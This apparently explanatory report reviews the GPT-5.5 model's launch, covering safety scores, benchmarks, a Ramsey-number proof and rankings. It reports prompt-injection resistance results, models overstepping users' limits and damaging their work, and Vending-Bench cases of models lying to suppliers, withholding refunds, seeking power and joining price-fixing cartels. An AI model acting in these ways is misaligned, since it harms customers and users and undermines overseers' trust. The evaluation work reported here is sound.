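| Confirms financial transactions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confirms high-stakes messages | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Confirms other risky actions | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 improved a lot at undoing its own changes, but its score for preserving the user's work rose by only four points, and it still fell short in 43% of cases. Assuming a perfect reversion must leave the user's work intact, GPT-5.5 also removed its own changes correctly in about nine out of ten cases where it preserved the user's work, compared with about one in three for GPT-5.4. OpenAI deliberately tested long, difficult sessions, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would see. They are still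 a good reason to commit work to version control, which keeps earlier copies, before letting an agent clean up.

The last three rows measure whether the model asks the user before doing something risky on a computer. GPT-5.5 didn't improve on GPT-5.4 here, and did very slightly worse on high-stakes messages. The scores are near 1, so there is little room to improve, but the remaining failures matter because a payment or an email is harder to undo than a code change. OpenAI sets the rules for when to ask in each session's instructions. Developers who use the API can change those rules, and relaxing them removes some of the protection that these scores measure.

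Web pages and documents can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, known as prompt injection. OpenAI tested the model on known attacks placed in data returned by outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If these are the shares of attacks the models resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This is the most worrying result in this part of the system card for someone about to give an agent access to their inbox.

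### What the engineers said

OpenAI's launch announcement included praise from several early users. An engineer at Nvidia said that losing access to GPT-5.5 felt like having "a limb amputated". Michael Truell, who runs the coding tool Cursor, said the model stayed on task significantly longer without stopping early. Pietro Schirano, head of the design company MagicPath, had it merge a branch with hundreds of changes into a main branch that had also changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 did this in one attempt, in about 20 minutes.

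Dan Shipper, who heads the media and software company Every, described the most informative test. After launching an app, Shipper spent days on a bug before one of Every's best engineers rewrote part of the system. Shipper then gave the broken version to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and only GPT-5.5 arrived at the same kind of rewrite. Unlike most testimonials, Shipper's compared the models from the same starting point and against a known good answer. But it covered only one bug, and OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish. Some of the people OpenAI quoted also had a stake in the model's success, since Nvidia sold OpenAI chips and Cursor sells access to OpenAI's models.

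SemiAnalysis also had early access from OpenAI, through a testing program that lasted a few weeks, but its account is much more mixed. Kan and colleagues write that nearly all the firm's engineers had used Claude exclusively, and had coded with OpenAI's models only inside other companies' tools. After GPT-5.5, most of them alternated between Codex and Claude depending on the task. One used Codex to review proposed changes, look for bugs, explain existing code and write documentation, and thought it understood the structure of code better.

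The main complaint was that Codex took instructions too literally. People tend to give coding agents short, badly thought-out requests, and these engineers found Claude Code better at guessing what they meant. OpenAI had advertised nearly the opposite, telling customers they could give GPT-5.5 "a messy, multi-part task" and trust it to work out how to do it.

The firm's engineers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard for their data on AI chips and supplied an existing dashboard as an example. Opus reproduced the example's homepage, which linked to all the tabs. GPT-5.5 left it out, although the team was sure it would have built one if told to. But GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. Opus made up many of its numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts meant for Google's TPUs. Neither model got everything right the first time. The firm didn't use Opus 4.7 for this comparison,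 so the test doesn't show which company had the better model in late April.

GPT-5.5's missing homepage was arguably a less serious mistake than an invented number in a chart. The user can easily spot the missing page and fix it with one more sentence of instruction, but the invented number may go unnoticed until a client finds it. Still, someone building a new product from a vague idea might well prefer the model that needs less explaining.

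Some of the engineers settled on using both models in turn:

1. They start a new application or feature with Claude, which drafts the plan and the basic structure and writes a first working version.
2. They switch to Codex to solve the hard part of the problem or fix the bugs.

This order puts the open-ended work first, when the request is still vague and good guesses matter most. By the time Codex takes over, it has existing code to read and a specific fault to correct, so taking the instructions literally does less harm. Before GPT-5.5, the same engineers used Claude Code for both steps.

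OpenAI's own monitoring found that GPT-5.5 overstepped users' requests more often than GPT-5.4 did, which sounds like the reverse of excessive caution. To see how GPT-5.5 behaved in real work, OpenAI took recent coding sessions by its staff, had the model continue them from various points with simulated tools, and compared the results with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5 more often ignored limits that users had set on code changes, treated existing work as its own, or started acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all the misbehavior in this test was minor. The same model can be both too cautious and too quick to act, since a model that guesses badly at what people want will sometimes do too little and sometimes too much.

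The timing of the SemiAnalysis trial probably favored Codex. On April 23, Anthropic published a report on three bugs in Claude Code that had affected nearly all its users at various times between March 4 and April 20. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had noticed Claude getting worse without knowing why. They were therefore comparing a new OpenAI model with a Claude Code that had been malfunctioning for some of those weeks. The bugs don't explain why the engineers liked GPT-5.5 so much more than OpenAI's earlier models, but they make the engineers' move away from Claude weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 had overtaken it.

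Missing features held back the move to Codex. Many of the engineers wanted two things that Claude Code offered and Codex lacked: fast mode with a million-token context window, and a way to move a session between laptop and phone. Kan and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had to add features faster to win more users, even if it had the better model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reports that OpenAI later put ChatGPT, Codex and the API into a single product organization, and that Brockman told staff the company would turn ChatGPT and Codex into "one unified agentic experience for all."

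## What could it do in mathematics and science?

GPT-5.5 was stronger at research-level mathematics than either publicly available rival in April 2026. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that test, it solved 17 of 48 problems, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11. After Epoch AI corrected faults in the test that had lowered every model's score, GPT-5.5 reached about 75%. An internal version also proved a theorem about Ramsey numbers, answering a question from 1971. In biology, GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on one test of data analysis and 25% on a harder one.

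### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with professional mathematicians. The original version had 350 problems, all but 12 of them private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 were the base set of 300, and Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

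The model can reason at length and run Python code before it must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. This makes grading automatic, but the model doesn't have to prove its answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, accepted models' solutions to them but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about.

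OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch should have been more open with them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the connection and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. No other AI developer had this access, which could have helped OpenAI train its models for the test.

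Epoch AI kept back the remaining solutions partly to check for this. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the hidden Tier 4 problems. These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's access explains its lead on Tier 4, though they come from GPT-5.5's predecessors.

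### The scores at launch

| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 problems solved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 39.6% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 35.4% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% | 38.0% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% | 27.1% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 22.9% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 16.7% | 8 |

The percentages come from OpenAI's launch table, and the last column converts them into numbers of problems. Epoch AI presumably ran the Tier 4 tests, since OpenAI could see only 28 of the 48 problems.

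A lead of six problems out of 48 is small and could be luck. But GPT-5.5 also solved 23 more problems than Opus 4.7 on Tiers 1 to 3, and a total lead of 29 is unlikely to be chance.

GPT-5.5 solved four more Tier 4 problems than GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved only one more than its predecessor. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4, it solved about 18 different problems across all the runs, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly that many in one run.

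### Errors in the test

In May 2026, Epoch AI flagged about a third of the FrontierMath problems as possibly faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version on June 12 and reported that the full audit had found "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI had once estimated that 7% were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones.

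A faulty problem usually makes a model look less able than it is, because a model that reasons correctly gets no credit. The answer key may be wrong, the grading program may reject a correct answer, or the question may differ from the one its author meant to ask. Epoch AI had found two such cases in Tier 4 in January. In one, the grader was faulty, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. In the other, the question was wrong, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI fixed it. On a test of 48 problems, each error of this kind lowers a model's score by about two percentage points.

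Errors also make strong models look more alike. The audit corrected or deleted 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If nobody could have received credit for those, the highest possible score would have been 57%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%. The real limit was probably higher, since the key may still have had the right answer for some faulty problems. Even so, a limit would help explain why the top three models in the table are within 2.4 points of one another on those tiers.

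On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 has 41 private problems left, so GPT-5.5 solved about 31 of them and Claude Fable 5 about 36.

The corrections can explain most of GPT-5.5's rise from 35%, but not all of it. Deleting seven faulty problems raises the score from 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Epoch AI corrected another 12, so even if GPT-5.5 had failed all of them before and solved all of them afterward, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. The other two or so successes probably reflect different settings or ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

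Epoch AI wrote that the correction raised scores across the board but left the models in a similar order. GPT-5.5 lost first place because Anthropic released a better model, Fable 5, which also scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. With the correction, GPT-5.5's apparent failure rate on the hardest problems fell from about two-thirds in April to a quarter in June.

### A proof about Ramsey numbers

Six guests are enough to guarantee that a party includes either three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any one guest must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If the guest knows three, and any two of those three know each other, then those two and the guest all know one another. If no two of the three know each other, they are all strangers. The same argument works with the relationships reversed if the guest is a stranger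 to three.

Five guests are not enough to guarantee a trio who all know each other or a trio who are all strangers. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only the two people beside them, there is no trio of either kind. Six guests are always enough, so the Ramsey number R(3,3) is 6.

More generally, R(*k*,*ℓ*) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include *k* mutual friends or *ℓ* mutual strangers. Mathematicians call these numbers off-diagonal when *k* and *ℓ* differ, and often study them with *k* fixed as *ℓ* grows. Exact values are very hard to find. Nobody knows R(3,10), according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*.

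The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1971 what happens to a Ramsey number when *ℓ* goes up by one. R(3,4) is 9, which is 50% more than R(3,3), and R(3,9) is 36, which is 29% more than R(3,8). Erdős wanted to know whether the percentage increase eventually shrinks to nothing. It does, as *On the ratio of R(k, ℓ) and R(k, ℓ+1)* proves in three pages credited to an internal OpenAI model. For every fixed *k*, as *ℓ* grows,

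R(*k*, *ℓ* + 1) / R(*k*, *ℓ*) → 1.

The proof assumes the opposite and arrives at a contradiction:

1. Suppose the increase stays above some fixed percentage however large *ℓ* gets. Take the largest possible party with no *k* mutual friends and no *ℓ* + 1 mutual strangers.
2. Pick any guest and look at the people this guest doesn't know. They can't include *ℓ* mutual strangers, because the guest would make it *ℓ* + 1. There must therefore be fewer than R(*k*,*ℓ*) of them, which means that every guest knows a substantial share of the party.
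3. Choose a few guests at random and gather the people they all know. With so many friendships, some choice produces a large group in which any small set of people has many friends in common. This technique is called dependent random choice.
4. That group is large enough to contain about *k*/2 mutual friends, and those people have enough friends in common to supply the rest. Together they make *k* mutual friends, which the party was not supposed to have.

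OpenAI called this "a surprising and useful mathematical argument". It was a real but modest contribution to research. A question can stay open for decades because few people work on it, and a three-page proof using standard tools suggests that this one wasn't among the hardest. The theorem is also little help with Ramsey numbers of any practical size. In one worked-out version of the proof, *ℓ* has to reach about 10^72 before the bound guarantees an increase below 10% for *k* = 3.

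The theorem also doesn't determine how large these numbers are. In May, Bradač (2026) proved a stronger result in *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers*, showing that for fixed *k* the numbers grow like *ℓ*^(*k*−1), up to powers of the logarithm of *ℓ*. An internal OpenAI model made the final improvement to the proof, building on Bradač's ideas.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-5.5 worked on the 1971 question in "a custom harness". Neither the announcement nor the proof explains what the harness did. It might have run thousands of attempts and discarded the bad ones, or given the model more time and a way to check its work. The announcement also leaves out the cost and how much people helped. A mathematician who subscribed to ChatGPT in April therefore had no reason to expect the same performance.

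The proof is not in doubt. OpenAI says it was later verified in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Anyone can also inspect Choi's version, in *OpenAI's Erdős proof in Lean 4*, which is about 2,700 lines long. Much of that length comes from steps that mathematicians take for granted. Choi needed about 1,100 lines for an argument about random networks and about 600 for routine algebra.

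A successful Lean check rules out a hidden gap in the reasoning, provided that the statement at the top correctly translates the original question. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the same condition for its own problems. People still have to read that statement, and Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting.

### Analyzing biological data

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 80.5% on BixBench, which it called the highest result among models with published scores. BixBench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests how well models analyze biological data. It has 205 open-ended questions based on 61 analyses from scientific studies, according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). Each analysis comes with a hypothesis or finding and the data behind it, and the model has to write and run code to answer the questions. A score of 80.5% corresponds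 to 165 correct answers.

GPT-5.5 did much worse on GeneBench, which OpenAI introduced on launch day. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 103 problems in genetics and related fields. In each, the model must calculate one quantity, such as the strength of a gene's effect, from messy data without being told how.

| Model | GeneBench pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25.6% |
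| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model from another company | 11.2% |

GeneBench problems are hard because mistakes accumulate. Each problem has between 3 and 13 points (the median is six) where a plausible but wrong choice leads to a wrong final answer. A model might have to spot swapped samples, remove the effect of a faulty machine and then choose the right statistical method. A model that made six independent decisions, each with an 80% chance of being right, would reach the right final answer only 26% of the time. That is close to GPT-5.5's score, and it may explain how a model can do well on BixBench and still fail most of GeneBench.

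Li and Ho describe a gap between "noticing and acting". The models often identified a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis that the sign had shown to be invalid. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did better than older models mainly because they more often corrected their analysis after identifying such a sign.

Li and Ho simulated all the data, which let them make sure that each problem had one defensible answer and that wrong methods missed it by a clear margin. Experts can reasonably disagree about how to analyze a real dataset, and it may not support any firm answer. Simulation therefore makes the grading fair but the work somewhat tidier than real research. Li and Ho both work at OpenAI, so the large lead over Gemini needs outside confirmation. The low absolute scores are easier to trust, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its own new model look bad.

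OpenAI said in its announcement that GPT-5.5 was strong enough to speed up biomedical research "as a bona fide co-scientist". Li and Ho, writing on the same day, called the ability they had measured "as yet unreliable". Their description fits the evidence better, because a model that is right a quarter of the time can suggest analyses to an expert who will check them but can't be left to decide which drug to develop.

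OpenAI published a harder version of the test in June. Its *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while a model's attempt costs a few dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 28.7%, so the low cost helps only if the expert can recognize a wrong answer in much less than 20 hours. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed some of the problems for OpenAI, thought most of the models failed because they weren't cautious enough about errors in the data.

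*BixBench3* (2026) is a harder successor to FutureHouse's original test. In each of its 20 tasks, a model must rebuild the analysis of a published study from raw data, which averages 67 gigabytes per task.

### Two scientists' accounts

OpenAI's announcement included a testimonial from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory. Unutmaz gave GPT-5.5 Pro data on the activity of nearly 28,000 genes in 62 samples. The model produced a detailed report with findings and further questions. Unutmaz said the report would have taken the team months.

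In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone confirmed the findings. Data like this can easily produce false ones. Testing 28,000 genes at the usual 5% threshold would make about 1,400 look important by chance alone. The model may well have used the standard corrections for this, but the GeneBench results are a good reason to check.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki used GPT-5.5 in Codex for a task that is easier to verify. Given a single prompt, the model built an app in 11 minutes that draws two curved surfaces, marks where they meet and converts that curve into a standard equation. GPT-5.4 had earlier been the first model to solve a FrontierMath problem that Naskręcki wrote.

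AI mathematics advanced quickly after GPT-5.5's release. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry connected to a question Erdős posed in 1946, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026). By September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

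## How did reviewers and later rankings judge it?

Most reviewers found GPT-5.5 clearly better than GPT-5.4, and some who had relied on Anthropic's Claude for nearly everything began splitting their work between it and GPT-5.5. The most common complaint was that GPT-5.5 took instructions too literally. It ranked well below several Claude models in blind public votes. GPT-5.5 held first place on the Intelligence Index for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026.

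### What reviewers liked

Zvi Mowshowitz considered GPT-5.5 the first real competitor to Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, except on narrow tasks such as web search, where other models had already competed. He began using it for requests that he could specify exactly and that had a right answer, and kept Opus 4.7 for conversation and for work where the goal was still vague. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, used GPT-5.5 for research code and research questions, and Opus 4.7 for building apps and restructuring drafts.

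Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, focused on how much the model could produce from one request. The results included PDFs of more than 100 pages, whole papers, playable games and models of towns. He considered this a major leap. But Mowshowitz noticed that the review didn't compare GPT-5.5 with Opus on these tasks or any others. The review is good evidence of progress at OpenAI but not much evidence of which company was ahead.

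Dominik Peters, who uses the models for mathematics, retried problems from old conversations that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. GPT-5.5 seemed to solve many of them, though Peters still had to check the answers. Reusing the same problems is better than a general impression, but retrying only GPT-5.4's failures favors GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 would probably have solved some of them on a second attempt too, since its successes on FrontierMath varied from run to run.

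Mowshowitz also polled followers on social media. They preferred Claude to GPT by about two to one, both for coding and for other work, much as they had just after GPT-5.4 came out. Equal numbers said they had recently switched to OpenAI and to Anthropic. These followers probably lean toward Claude, but they would have leaned the same way in the earlier poll, so the lack of change suggests that the warm reviews had not yet won many of them over.

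### What they disliked

Others shared the SemiAnalysis engineers' view that the model was literal-minded. One early user found it smart and fast, but wrote that it missed intentions Claude would have picked up and took shortcuts even when told not to. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that it was "still mid at inferring intent". Some people like this trait, and it may be just what someone checking a proof wants. When the mathematician Daniel Litt asked the older GPT-5.2 for line-by-line comments on a draft, it commented on every line.

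Other users called the model lazy. One had given it a brainstorming procedure, but it skipped the procedure and answered at once. Another asked for help cutting words from a text, and it replaced a phrase with one of the same length. This user had switched on extended thinking, but suspected that the model put little effort into prompts it classified as simple.

In a detailed review, one reviewer attributed these faults to how OpenAI had trained the model. The reviewer thought GPT-5.5's basic abilities were much better than GPT-5.4's, but found less polish from post-training, the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. GPT-5.5 could describe the perfect approach to a problem when asked, then fail to use it when the same problem came up during a task. The reviewer expected GPT-5.6 to fix this within a month or two.

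This explanation fits Greg Brockman's statement before the launch that the first release would be an early version of what the new base model could support, but it is still an outsider's guess. GPT-5.2 was already literal, as Litt's example shows, so the new base can't be the whole cause.

Several users also complained that GPT-5.5 used up their subscription limits faster than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had promised it would use fewer tokens for the same Codex tasks. Both could be true if OpenAI counts each GPT-5.5 token more heavily against the limit, as the doubled API price suggests. A few people noticed no improvement. One reported that colleagues had tried the model, disliked it and gone back to GPT-5.4 or Claude Code.

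### Smaller independent tests

These anecdotes come from people who chose to post, several of whom had early access from OpenAI. Independent benchmarks from the same weeks are more systematic, and their results are mixed.

In SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored about the same overall as Opus 4.6, which was already a generation old. The firm ran only part of some tests and admitted that its harnesses were not ideal. This probably lowered both models' scores, but the conditions were similar for both.

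WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. With reasoning switched off for all models, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-5.4 and 76.4% for Opus 4.7. The gap to Opus is consistent with the results on GDPval-AA, where switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5.5's score far more than Opus's, so customers who do this to save time lose much of GPT-5.5's advantage.

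ZeroBench consists of very hard questions about images, and its testers report two scores from five attempts at each question.

| ZeroBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all five attempts | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Right on at least one attempt | 22% | 23% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 reliably answered slightly more questions than GPT-5.4, but the number it could answer at least occasionally was no higher. Both OpenAI models did much better than Opus, which reviewers had already found to be weak with images.

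Claude kept its lead on BullshitBench, which measures whether a model objects to a nonsensical question or answers it as if it made sense. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4, which is unsurprising given that it usually guessed on AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly.

### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, had early access to GPT-5.5 and ran it on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. The test is useful because small mistakes add up over hundreds of decisions, and because nobody tells the model how to behave.

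GPT-5.5 came third on Vending-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4 but behind Opus 4.7. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 without the deception and power-seeking that Andon Labs had seen in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6, lying to suppliers and refusing customers refunds it owed them. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version, in which models compete for business.

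Andon Labs mostly ruled out cheating as the reason Opus did better in the single-player version. Lying to suppliers led to worse deals than honest negotiation, and refusing refunds saved Opus about $424, far too little to account for its lead over GPT-5.5. Opus was better at running the business and would have won without the dishonesty.

The reason for this behavior is less clear. Mowshowitz suggests that Claude may recognize the simulation as a game and lie as a person might in the board game *Diplomacy*. Opus 4.7 lied throughout, which Andon Labs took as a sign of an inherent tendency. A good *Diplomacy* player earns trust first and betrays it late, but that works only if the player knows when the game will end, so the constant lying doesn't rule out Mowshowitz's explanation. He proposed a better test, which is to give Claude a similar but real business with equally low stakes and see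 whether it ever cheats a customer.

Andon Labs called GPT-5.5's tactics clean, which is slightly generous. According to Mowshowitz, the model was willing to join price-fixing cartels and sometimes lied when confronted about it. In most countries, price fixing could get a real shop into serious legal trouble.

### Why voters preferred Claude

The website Arena, formerly LMArena, turns visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into ratings similar to Elo. On April 27, GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories.

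GPT-5.5 ranked lower on Arena than on the Intelligence Index partly because Arena lists several versions of Claude separately, so a model can fall to seventh while trailing only one or two other companies. Reasoning effort can't explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 59 on the Index, still ahead of every rival. Its Arena ratings looked better for OpenAI than its rank did. In web development, it rated about 50 points above GPT-5.4, which corresponds to winning 57% of their direct contests.

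The rest comes from what people ask and what they can judge. Artificial Analysis picks hard tests because easy ones no longer separate the best models. Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, and much of it is easy enough that both answers are correct, so the vote depends on tone, layout and length. When a question is hard, many voters can't tell which answer is right, while a graded test has an answer key. A short, vague request for a web page also favors the model that best guesses what the visitor had in mind, which reviewers thought was GPT-5.5's greatest weakness.

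GPT-5.5's best Arena result was second place in search. That supports this account a little, because search users usually want a correct fact and the answer comes with sources they can check.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* is right that benchmarks measure what a model can accomplish, but it claims too much when it concludes that votes measure what the model is like to work with. A visitor to Arena sees one reply, or perhaps a short conversation, which gives them little chance to see GPT-5.5's strengths in finding bugs and carrying out long, well-defined jobs. Some of the SemiAnalysis engineers, by contrast, used it regularly for their own work alongside Claude. The votes are a better guide for someone choosing a chatbot to answer everyday questions or to make a web page from a one-line request.

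### Five weeks in first place

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 on the Intelligence Index, 1.2 points above GPT-5.5's 60.2. The difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of up to 1.4 points, so Opus 4.8 was probably ahead, but a second run could have reversed the order. GPT-5.5's lead in April had been more than twice as large as this gap.

George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, described the change to engineers in early June, in a talk reproduced in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. He said the firm's job would be much easier if only first place mattered, but cost and speed gave people reasons to use other models. Running the index on Opus 4.8 cost over $4,000, compared with about $3,400 for GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison of coding agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code each cost more than $4 per task. The coding tool Cursor, with its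 own Composer 2.5 model, came fairly close to them for less than 50 cents per task.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 64.9, nearly five points above GPT-5.5, with the best result on five of the ten tests. The lead was too large to be due to chance, but Opus 4.8 contributed to it, because Anthropic's safety filters passed some requests to that model in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly scientific questions. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8.

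### How 60 points became 55

On June 16, GPT-5.5's score fell to 55 because Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1 of the index and rescored every model. OpenAI had not changed GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the phone-company support test with τ³-Bench Banking, which is set in a bank. It introduced a second version of GDPval-AA, gave agentic tasks more weight, and dropped IFBench, which no longer separated the leading models.

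The change to GDPval-AA probably lowered GPT-5.5's score the most. The new version rates models on a scale that sets the work of human experts at 1000 points. GPT-5.5 got 1531, down from 1777 on the old scale. If Artificial Analysis converts these ratings into a score out of 100 by the rule it uses for AA-Briefcase, GPT-5.5's result fell from 64 to 52. At the test's new weight of 20%, that would subtract about 2.5 points from the total. Dropping IFBench removed one of GPT-5.5's better results, 75.9%, and would subtract roughly another point. These two changes would account for most of the five-point fall.

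The new rating also depends heavily on the judge. Under the Elo formula, a 531-point lead over the human experts means winning about 95% of comparisons. When OpenAI had people judge GPT-5.5's work on the same kind of tasks, the model won or tied 84.9%. The two setups differ in other ways, but the panel of AI judges may well rate AI work more favorably than human experts do.

Scores from version 4.0 can't be converted to version 4.1 with a simple correction. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both dropped about five points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped eleven. Adding five points to every version 4.1 score would therefore give the wrong figure for Gemini, and there is no reason to expect it to work for models that were never run on the older tests.

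Index scores also depend on which model grades the answers. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which used a newer model to check answers on three tests and corrected errors in the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's lead in April.

Later revisions changed the order of the models as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September, 53 about a week later, and 50 on Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53 in September, but Artificial Analysis now gives it 57. Comparing Fable 5.1's first score with GPT-6 Astra's latest would wrongly put Fable 5.1 nine points ahead, and comparing Fable 5.1's latest score with GPT-5.5's 60 from April would make Anthropic's September model look worse than GPT-5.5. Raschka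 stores the date with each set of scores because a difference between versions can come from the tests, the models or both.

### The models that followed

The table follows first place on the index from GPT-5.5's launch. Scores can be compared within a version but not between versions.

| Date in 2026 | Version | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, 57 each |
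| May 28 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| June 9 | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5, 65 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 |
| June 16 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 |
| July 17 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 |
| July 24 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| September 1 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| September 9 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 each | |
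| November 18 | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

On June 16, Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, so Opus 4.8 was the highest-scoring model available, with GPT-5.5 one point behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all led since. Google took the lead on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try at first.

GPT-5.5 fell quickly in the ranking in July, when four companies released leading models in eight days. Artificial Analysis counted six companies with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. One was China's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, two points more than GPT-5.5. A week later, Claude Opus 5 took first place with 61 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and, like GPT-5.5, often answered when uncertain.

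OpenAI returned to first place in September, tied with Anthropic. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just given Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the highest score in the index's history. GPT-6 Astra then matched Fable 5.1 on a harder version of the index at about 40% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Artificial Analysis kept the index fairly stable for eight months, then started four versions in September alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave two reasons for the first: models were improving too fast for the old tests, and developers could tune models to any test whose questions and answers were public. Version 4.2 doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%.

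Version 5 of the index, introduced in October, has nine tests. None of the ten from April remains in its original form. The new version includes revised or harder versions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, but no longer includes GDPval-AA, which GPT-5.5 led at its launch.

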